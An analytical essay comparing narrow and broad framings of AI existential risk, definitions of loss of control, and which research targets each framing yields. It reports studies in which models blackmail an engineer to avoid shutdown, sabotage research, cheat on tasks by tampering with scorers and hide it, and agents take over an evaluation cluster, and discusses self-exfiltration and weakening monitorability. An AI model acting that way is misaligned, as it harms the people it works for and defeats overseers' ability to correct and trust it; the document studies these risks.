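# Narrow and broad framings of AI risk: effects on research agendas and coalitions

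## The two ways of stating the risk, and who uses them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating people, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that don't match what people want. After 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing mostly online, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

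The worry became a public cause in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in an open letter whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* quotes both. People could agree with either statement while having quite different catastrophes in mind.

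People who describe the catastrophe do so in one of two ways. In the narrow framing, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and seek power to achieve them. In the broad framing, humans lose control by any path, whether or not AI systems behave this way. The broad framing includes the narrow one as a special case, so people can accept both, but they still have to choose which to put first in a grant proposal, a bill or a leaflet.

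### The narrow statement

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the standard version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), building it on two definitions.

Loosely, a system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith uses a stricter definition, under which misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock was still pursuing its intended objective, so it is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith compares this difference to the one between an employee who gives a bad presentation and an employee who steals from the company. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, has a looser definition, under which misalignment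 can also be a conflict with the values or norms of society as a whole. Under that definition, a system that does exactly what its developer wants could still count as misaligned, so the two framings start to overlap.

Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals, such as money, computing resources, infrastructure, social influence, and the ability to avoid being switched off. Power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply electricity to town A but not town B during certain storms. That behavior is misaligned and could be quite harmful, but it doesn't threaten humanity. If the same system hacked into other computers to improve its routing, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it, it would be seeking power.

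The argument then has six premises, which in plain words run as follows.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would get them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
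3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than versions that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do meet such inputs, and seek power with serious effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
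6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put the first at about 65% and all six at about 5%, which implies roughly 8% for the other five together, given the first. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

The argument depends heavily on the step from bad goals to power-seeking, usually called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with almost any faulty goal has a reason to want it. Carlsmith illustrates this on a small scale with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek. Their reward depended only on hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in the arena, because the team that controlled them tended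 to win.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis and lists it among the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. Others have tried to prove versions of it as theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to those theorems.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking, though misalignment in general can do harm. Carlsmith argues that a faulty system that doesn't seek power can only do damage with the power it already has, and won't fight the people who come to stop it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how this kind of problem, unlike an adversary that plans, would reach existential scale before anyone contained it.

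### Broad statements

There is no standard broad statement. There are several, and they differ in which part of the narrow story they drop.

Some accounts of AI risk don't require a system to disobey. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligent system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and the system complies. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power such systems give people, and that whether any of them goes rogue is secondary. He argues that training systems to refuse such requests is an unstable safeguard, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. *Position* (2026), which calls for "planet-centered" AI, makes a similar argument about slower harms, saying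 that well-aligned systems, deployed widely, can still worsen existing environmental and social crises.

Others state the risk without assuming a single misaligned system. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, objects that most research on the subject has made that assumption. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. In its fictional example, automated companies pursuing ordinary commercial aims come to trade mainly with one another, until the network uses up resources that humans need and nobody can agree on how to shut it down.

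In the remaining versions, people give up power without AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes humans losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any coordinated power-seeking. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. This depends on what "control" means, and there are competing definitions.

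The narrow and broad framings mostly don't have separate groups of supporters. Chin and colleagues find that "AI loss of control" typically refers to takeover by capable, misaligned systems, so the narrow framing is the default. But AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists ten arguments and, for eight of them, names people who have spoken favourably of the argument. Some names appear more than once. The researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra appear under both the narrow argument, about competent agents with the wrong goals, and the argument that humans will lose control by leaving most decisions to better decision-makers. Carlsmith appears under two broad arguments, one about events moving too fast for people to steer and one about what some humans would do with much more power. Carlsmith's own report describes its argument as one version of the worry among others,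 and sets aside the wider problem of "making AI go well" as mostly outside its scope.

### Framing and probability

People who share a framing discuss the same paths to catastrophe but can disagree about how likely those paths are. Within the narrow framing, Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in extinction, while Carlsmith carefully set out the same kind of danger and gave it about a 5% chance. Someone using the broad framing could likewise accept that every path in the last few paragraphs is possible and still expect institutions to cope, as they eventually did with the ozone hole. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response, but thinks it is stronger in the short term than over the medium term.

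For the same person and the same outcome, the broad probability can't be lower than the narrow one, because it covers more cases. So Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of existential risk from AI in general. Alex Lawsen makes a related complaint on the Alignment Forum that forecasts that break one failure story into a chain of claims can miss pathways that don't fit the chain. Nielsen describes sceptics who also overlook other pathways when they find a rogue superintelligence implausible and conclude that there is no existential risk at all.

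The speed of a catastrophe is also separate from whether the framing is narrow or broad. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are sudden, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock brings them down. Decisive catastrophes often match the narrow framing and accumulative ones the broad framing, but not always. Carlsmith's argument does not require a sudden takeover, and Nielsen's engineered virus would be about as sudden as a catastrophe can be.

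### Two research communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with failures and severe risks of advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats existential risk as a priority. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the community a technical agenda that included reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't fully check). Researchers in the community usually ask whether a system will do what its makers intend, and how anyone could tell. Much of their early discussion took place in blog posts and online forums, but they now also submit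 papers to large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

This community's research areas include interpretability, evaluations and AI control. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. AI control is research on keeping a system's use safe even if the system is misaligned, for instance by monitoring it and limiting what it can reach. Control work deliberately starts by assuming that the system is misaligned. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) follows earlier work in sorting arguments for a system's safety into inability (it couldn't do the harm), control (safeguards would stop it) and alignment (it wouldn't try). The paper also endorses assuming misalignment as a precaution and leaving out the alignment argument.

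The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and harms from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller place its roots in critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies are made and used. A well-known example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of bias in commercial face-analysis software. A safety researcher might diagnose a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who set the objective, whose interests it serves and who is responsible for the damage. Ethics researchers tend to propose institutional remedies, such as regulation, legal accountability and giving the people affected a say in the design. The community's main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

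The two groups rarely publish together, as Roytburg and Miller's count of co-authorships shows, and they have sometimes criticized each other sharply in public. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Still, the two communities do not match the two framings, since Critch, Russell and Kulveit are safety researchers who argue for broad statements of the risk, and *TASRA* counts racism and misinformation among the factors that weaken humanity's ability to survive.

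### Four claims about what the choice does

If framing affected only the wording of opening paragraphs, it would hardly be worth arguing about. Four claims about its practical effects need testing.

The narrow framing is supposed to give researchers concrete technical targets. Its premises are about the behaviour of particular systems, so a laboratory can at least try to check some of them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's argument as plainer claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. It seems a test could settle that claim, but it is less obvious what test would show that a civilization is losing control.

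The broad framing is supposed to favour governance and societal resilience (the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm). If obedient systems can still lead to catastrophe, fixing the systems won't be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that their scenario calls for substantially different research and policy. But they also ask for new technical research, so the broad framing may be less closely tied to governance than the claim suggests.

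Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile people worried about extinction with people worried about present harms, because on that view the catastrophe builds up from present harms. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of rogue superintelligence distracts from problems such as surveillance and disinformation, and that attention to those problems could bring many parties together. People who accept the same description of a danger may still not support the same laws.

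Finally, each framing is said to be open to its own kind of safety-washing, which means presenting capability gains, routine product work or empty commitments as progress on safety. Under the narrow framing, a company has commercial reasons to do some alignment work whatever it thinks about extinction, because, as Carlsmith notes, a system that won't behave as its designers intend is often less useful to them. Nielsen argues that much alignment research speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. The broad framing is vulnerable because it is vague. If any path to lost control counts, a company can attach the word "safety" to almost anything it was going to do anyway.

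## What counts as loss of control under different definitions

People use "loss of control" in both narrow and broad senses. Some mean that an AI system has escaped the control of the people who run it, while others mean that people can no longer bring about what they want, whatever AI systems are doing. Its meaning also varies in other industries. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the phrase can refer to a car swerving off its driver's path, an aircraft leaving its flight path or a nuclear site losing track of its fuel. In AI, the choice of meaning matters in practice because a European code and an American bill both use the phrase to set out what companies or officials should look for.

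### Five definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, this requires systems that are capable of undermining human control, tend to use their capabilities that way, and are deployed where they have the chance to do so. A footnote restricts the discussion to "active" loss of control, excluding "passive" loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions.

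The 2025 edition had a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had complained that this left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. Such cases do count under the 2026 wording.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". It separately lists misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking as things from which the risk "may emerge". The definition sets no condition on how hard it would be to regain control.

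Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. Under their bill, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters its rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
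- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last item requires harm, so the definition, read literally, counts it as loss of control when a chatbot answers in English after its user asked for French.

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature and proposed three degrees instead of another single definition. *Deviation* is small harm that is easy to stop. *Bounded* loss of control is great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximal, permanent harm, with human extinction as the main example. They count only the last two as loss of control.

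Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and complain that most writers on the subject never explain what it is. Their definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that only luck could deliver, such as winning the lottery.

On this view, control has four aspects. One example is an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. First, that person must be able to set the target and change it later. Second, there must be a working control loop, here a thermometer to sense the temperature, something to decide how to respond, and a heater to act. Third, the heater must be powerful enough for the coldest day, which is a simple case of what cyberneticists call requisite variety, the capacity to cope with whatever disturbances the environment produces. Fourth, the parts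 must have aligned goals, so that the heating and the air conditioning don't work against each other.

Control can fail at any of these points. In an example from Chin and colleagues, AI causes the failure by disruption alone when AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. The courts still have their judges and powers, but they have more to deal with than they can handle.

This definition also has a weakness, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to whoever sets the goal and to the context. If people gradually learned to want only what their AI systems already provide, they would be setting attainable goals and reaching them, which would look like control. Chin and colleagues could reply that they count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, but then somebody has to judge which goals are productive.

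### Misalignment, reversibility and capability

None of the five definitions requires a misaligned AI. Bengio and colleagues call misalignment the more common concern, but they allow that a person might direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be freer. The European Commission treats misalignment as one of several possible sources. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists unintended goals as one of seven items, and Stix and colleagues accept "pure malfunctions" as a trigger.

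Not all five definitions are broad. The first four still require an AI system to escape someone's control. Only Chin and colleagues clearly count a loss in which every AI system does what its owner asked. Safety engineers would find that idea ordinary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries to AI. One of its starting points is that the whole arrangement could become hazardous even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it.

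The definitions differ more sharply on whether the loss must be permanent. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least extremely hard to undo. The EU code lists difficulty of reversal as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, not an essential one, and the American bill doesn't mention it. Stix and colleagues make it a matter of degree, as do Chin and colleagues, who add that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A company can lose control of one product and keep control of its finances, and the same event can take control from one group and give it to another.

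The definitions also differ in how capable a system must be. Bengio and colleagues have in mind systems substantially more capable than those of early 2026, able to plan over long periods, evade oversight and resist attempts to stop them. The EU code covers risks specific to the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. However, the experts who led the code's drafting wrote, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties for such models. The American bill's definition would fit any AI system, but its testing programme is for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

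Chin and colleagues think AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and has done so for a long time. One of their examples is a chatbot that offered Air Canada's customers discounts that violated company policy.

### How fast control goes

None of the definitions sets a time limit. Speed is another of the EU code's contributing characteristics, and Bengio and colleagues note that scenarios vary in how quickly they unfold. But definitions that leave out passive loss exclude many of the slow cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophic risks.

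Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which strike suddenly, from accumulative ones, which build up until a shock brings on collapse. This distinction explains why sudden and gradual loss of control might need separate treatment, since the two paths differ in how the damage spreads as well as in how long it takes. Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive path with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that takes over whatever it needs to make more paper clips. This single system reaches into every important part of the economy and pushes all of it in the same direction, and each gain helps it make the next. The accumulative path involves many AI systems, each connected to only some parts of society. Their effects start out local and then interact, as changes in politics and the economy feed back into each other.

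Kasirzadeh's example of the accumulative path is set in 2035. Convincing fakes make it nearly impossible to tell what is real. Criminals break into household devices on a large scale, governments watch everyone, and people stop trusting institutions. Opaque AI-designed financial products and high-speed trading make markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The attack is quick, but years of smaller damage have already weakened society.

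It is hard to say when anyone in this story loses control. A definition that requires an AI system to be outside anyone's control would cover at most the final cyberattack, and perhaps not even that if human hackers ordered it. Chin and colleagues' definition would apply much earlier, for instance when citizens can no longer sense what is going on around them.

However, this kind of account is hard to test. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, and leaves modeling the feedback loops and identifying early warning signs of collapse to future work. The accumulative path also differs from gradual disempowerment. It ends in collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment people could permanently lose their influence while society kept running smoothly.

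### Apollo's chart and what it leaves out

Stix and colleagues based their three degrees on a search of 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that described in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, including the EU code's and the American bill's. This left 40 scenarios, from which they kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

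They then plotted the 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is unfolding. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones back up.

Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale of dollars, where $1 is 0 and $550 trillion is 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is only illustrative, because they found no accepted figure for an existential catastrophe.

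Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The other four are strict, and all four are human extinction. The least costly of the 12 costs about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the lower threshold. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't refer to the mishaps of current AI systems. Their examples include a coding agent that wiped a live database after its user told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They class both as deviation.

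Stix and colleagues had little information about persistence, so their chart uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. They argue that the two are close enough for these 12 scenarios, but it means that every point falls on the diagonal and the chart has only one dimension. Severity and persistence can easily differ, and the chart has no good place for cases where they do. A model hiding on a stranger's servers could be extremely hard to remove and so far have harmed nobody, while the flash crash of 2010 caused enormous losses on paper that people quickly reversed.

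The inference about current mishaps is also weaker than it looks. People who write AI scenarios write about disasters because there is little reason to write a detailed story about a minor mishap, such as a deleted file. A survey of these scenarios shows what worries researchers, but it is only modest evidence of what the drafters of a law meant. Extinction may also be over-represented because, as Stix and colleagues point out, its harm is unusually easy to quantify.

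The largest gap is human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues deliberately put out of scope because it is too uncertain for their method. Excluding it means that nobody has to decide what self-government is worth in dollars, and officials get a threshold similar to ones they already use for floods and hurricanes. It also reduces the risk of "crying wolf", where people apply an alarming label to minor events until nobody takes it seriously. Their practical advice, to limit where AI systems are deployed and what they may do there, doesn't depend on settling what disempowerment would look like.

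This exclusion leaves out the slow cases. Economic damage would be a poor guide to those even without the uncertainty, because an economy could grow every year while people gradually lost all say in running it. The exclusion also affects Stix and colleagues' conclusion that the literature centres on bounded disasters, since they removed a whole family of scenarios before counting. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which it happens, and that society could already be on such a path. The exclusion seems reasonable for planning emergency responses. But using it to decide what researchers should work on would settle much of the argument between the narrow and broad framings by omitting one side's main example.

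### Five test cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to five specific cases, which makes the definitions easier to compare. Some of the answers are debatable, mostly because the drafters weren't thinking of those cases.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | European Commission | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Stix and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself out and hides | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Yes | Yes | Deviation or bounded, depending on the damage | Yes for its developer; for humanity, it depends what the model does next |
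| An agent deletes a database by mistake | No, this is a reliability failure | Literally yes, but probably not what the drafters meant | Yes, if it broke an instruction or exceeded its scope | No, this is deviation | Yes for the database's owner, at a low level |
| Institutions hand decisions to obedient AIs until voters cannot reverse it | No, this is passive loss | Probably not, unless nobody is able to switch the models off | No, the AIs follow their instructions | Out of scope | Yes for the voters |
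| A small group seizes a state with obedient AIs | No, the group controls the AIs | No, the group can direct the models | Only if the AIs broke their designers' rules | No, nothing malfunctioned | Yes for everyone outside the group |
| Trading agents crash a market together | No, this is a reliability failure between agents | Doubtful, if each firm can still stop its own agent | Possibly, as unpredictable and harmful behaviour | Possibly bounded, if the losses are large and hard to stop | Yes for investors and regulators, perhaps briefly |

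The definitions come closest to agreeing on the model that copies itself out. Most of the disagreement is about the two cases with obedient AIs. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, the seizure of the state doesn't count as loss of control because the AIs are not outside "anyone's" control, though the result might be much the same for the state's citizens. The American bill's phrase "designers or operators" makes this case harder to classify. If the plotters operate the AIs and the company that designed them had forbidden such uses, then an AI that obeys the plotters is breaking its designers' rules, and the bill's definition would apply.

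Three of the five definitions impose no obligations. One comes from Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, and the other two come from research papers. The remaining definitions are in the EU code and the American bill.

The EU code requires companies to always assess four specified risks, including loss of control, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs the code must therefore study whether the model could copy itself out. If a copy does escape, the company must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. It is less clear whether the deleted database counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that it falls outside the intended meaning, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

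The remaining three cases could still count as other systemic risks, which signatories must also look for. The code's examples include risks to democratic processes, risks to economic security and risks from concentrated power, and its list of possible sources includes models that collude or conflict with one another. But the company first judges whether any of this applies to its own model. A systemic risk also has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. This gives a company a fairly good excuse to skip the case of the voters, because institutions could hand over their decisions to less advanced models that were good enough.

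The American bill would put the main duty on the Department of Energy, which would have to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Developers would have to take part and supply their code, training data and model weights on request. Loss of control is one kind of adverse incident, so the department would have to study both the escaped model and the deleted database. The market crash might also qualify as a threat to critical infrastructure.

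The two cases with obedient AIs might fall under another heading, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", although a strict reader could take the "and" to require all three kinds of erosion at once. Even on a generous reading, the department would test one AI system at a time. That is a sensible way to find out whether a model can copy itself onto another server, but it won't reveal much about a crash caused by interactions between different firms' trading agents, or about voters who can't take back decisions from AIs that work properly.

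## Whether a narrow framing gives researchers clearer targets

Testing one AI system at a time has its limits for officials, but a single system is a convenient thing for a researcher to work on. The case for the narrow framing as a guide to research builds on this and has three premises:

1. The narrow framing locates the fault in a particular system, which has the wrong goals and acts on them.
2. Researchers can test a particular system. They can run it thousands of times, retrain it and examine its internal workings.
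3. Testable problems attract effort and show progress, because people can find out whether an idea worked.

If all this is right, a researcher who starts from misaligned systems should find a workable project more easily than one who starts from every way humans might lose control.

The narrow framing only partly locates the fault in one system. Carlsmith's early premises are about how particular systems behave, but the later ones are about whether power-seeking would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone, which no laboratory can test by experiment. Researchers can break the questions about particular systems into smaller problems, as Carlsmith does in a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*. These problems include judging a system's behaviour accurately, coping with a system that may be working against its testers, and dealing with the opacity of AI cognition. Carlsmith sorts the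 available tools into those for understanding and controlling behaviour and those for understanding what happens inside the system.

Some evidence suggests that researchers make progress on testable problems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", artificial setups in which researchers try to make a real model misbehave and then test remedies. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in the article that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Some people have drawn large conclusions from this kind of progress. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article is less confident, as its title suggests.

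A research target is clear, as the term is used here, if it has a named object to study, a measure, a result that would count as failure, and someone able to do the work. "Find out how often this model deletes other people's files to finish a job" meets all four criteria. "Make sure that a superintelligence has good values" meets almost none, because the system doesn't exist and nobody has agreed how to measure its values. That second target is about as narrow as a statement of the problem can be, so a narrow framing doesn't make a target clear by itself.

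### Evaluations, interpretability and control

Evaluations fit the four marks best. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating. The object is an agent running on a named model, and the measure is the share of runs in which the agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

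OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of capability, and a developer with a bad score has reason to think it can do better.

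These rates apply only to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but nobody knows how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in general, and the 0.8% figure doesn't measure that.

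Gray Swan lists the cheating test under loss of control, which it counts as a catastrophic risk. Deleting a colleague's file is not a catastrophe, so the connection needs an argument. Cawley (2026) gives one in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and goes on to specify settings with higher stakes. Christiano (2026) makes the connection more fully in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, arguing that current training produces models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. The main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take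 over completely. Those are large exceptions, and although the comparison may well be right, the tracker's percentages can't confirm it.

Interpretability also has a well-defined object, a model's internal workings, and plenty of people able to study it, but its measures are weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers hoped to map combinations of neurons to concepts, and had early success on artificially simple models. Then different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. When researchers tried to use the maps for tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

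More recent work is more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (roughly, the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main job. Some researchers at OpenAI greeted this as a historic advance. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons understood, because the two figures measure different things. Knowing the main job of 90% of a model's neurons also wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the model was deceiving its users, and it is unclear what percentage would count as a failure.

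AI control, which allows for the possibility that the model is misaligned, studies the model together with its monitors and the limits on what it can reach. The natural measure is how reliably this whole arrangement catches or prevents harmful behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" for the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system, and concludes from pre-release tests that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. This is bad news, but the fact that researchers could detect the decline is a sign of a good target.

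Control research may have a less clear target as AI systems become more capable. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to break down at some point, when humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that would happen. A control test needs somebody who can tell a failure from a success, so researchers might be unable to judge the results for much more capable systems.

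### Training a model not to blackmail

Anthropic's research on blackmail by AI models illustrates how researchers can use a concrete target. In 2025 the company placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour away. In one set of experiments they gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, further training on different data, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it had chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

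| Further training | Amount of data (tokens, or word fragments) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

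Training on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The advice data had about a twenty-eighth as much material as the largest set of dilemmas and worked as well, even though the AI in it never faces a dilemma or takes any action. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate rose to 19%.

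In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

How well the low scores carried over to other situations depended on how the model had been trained. Training on close copies of the test dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not on separate automated audits that looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic had used this approach on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies of the tests risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The model trained on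 advice, by contrast, did best overall on an older version of the audit.

This example strongly supports the argument for the narrow framing. Researchers had a numerical measure of the problem and tried the obvious remedy. An audit using a second measure showed that this remedy had mostly fixed the symptom, and the researchers then found a better remedy. Without the audit, they might have stopped at the first one.

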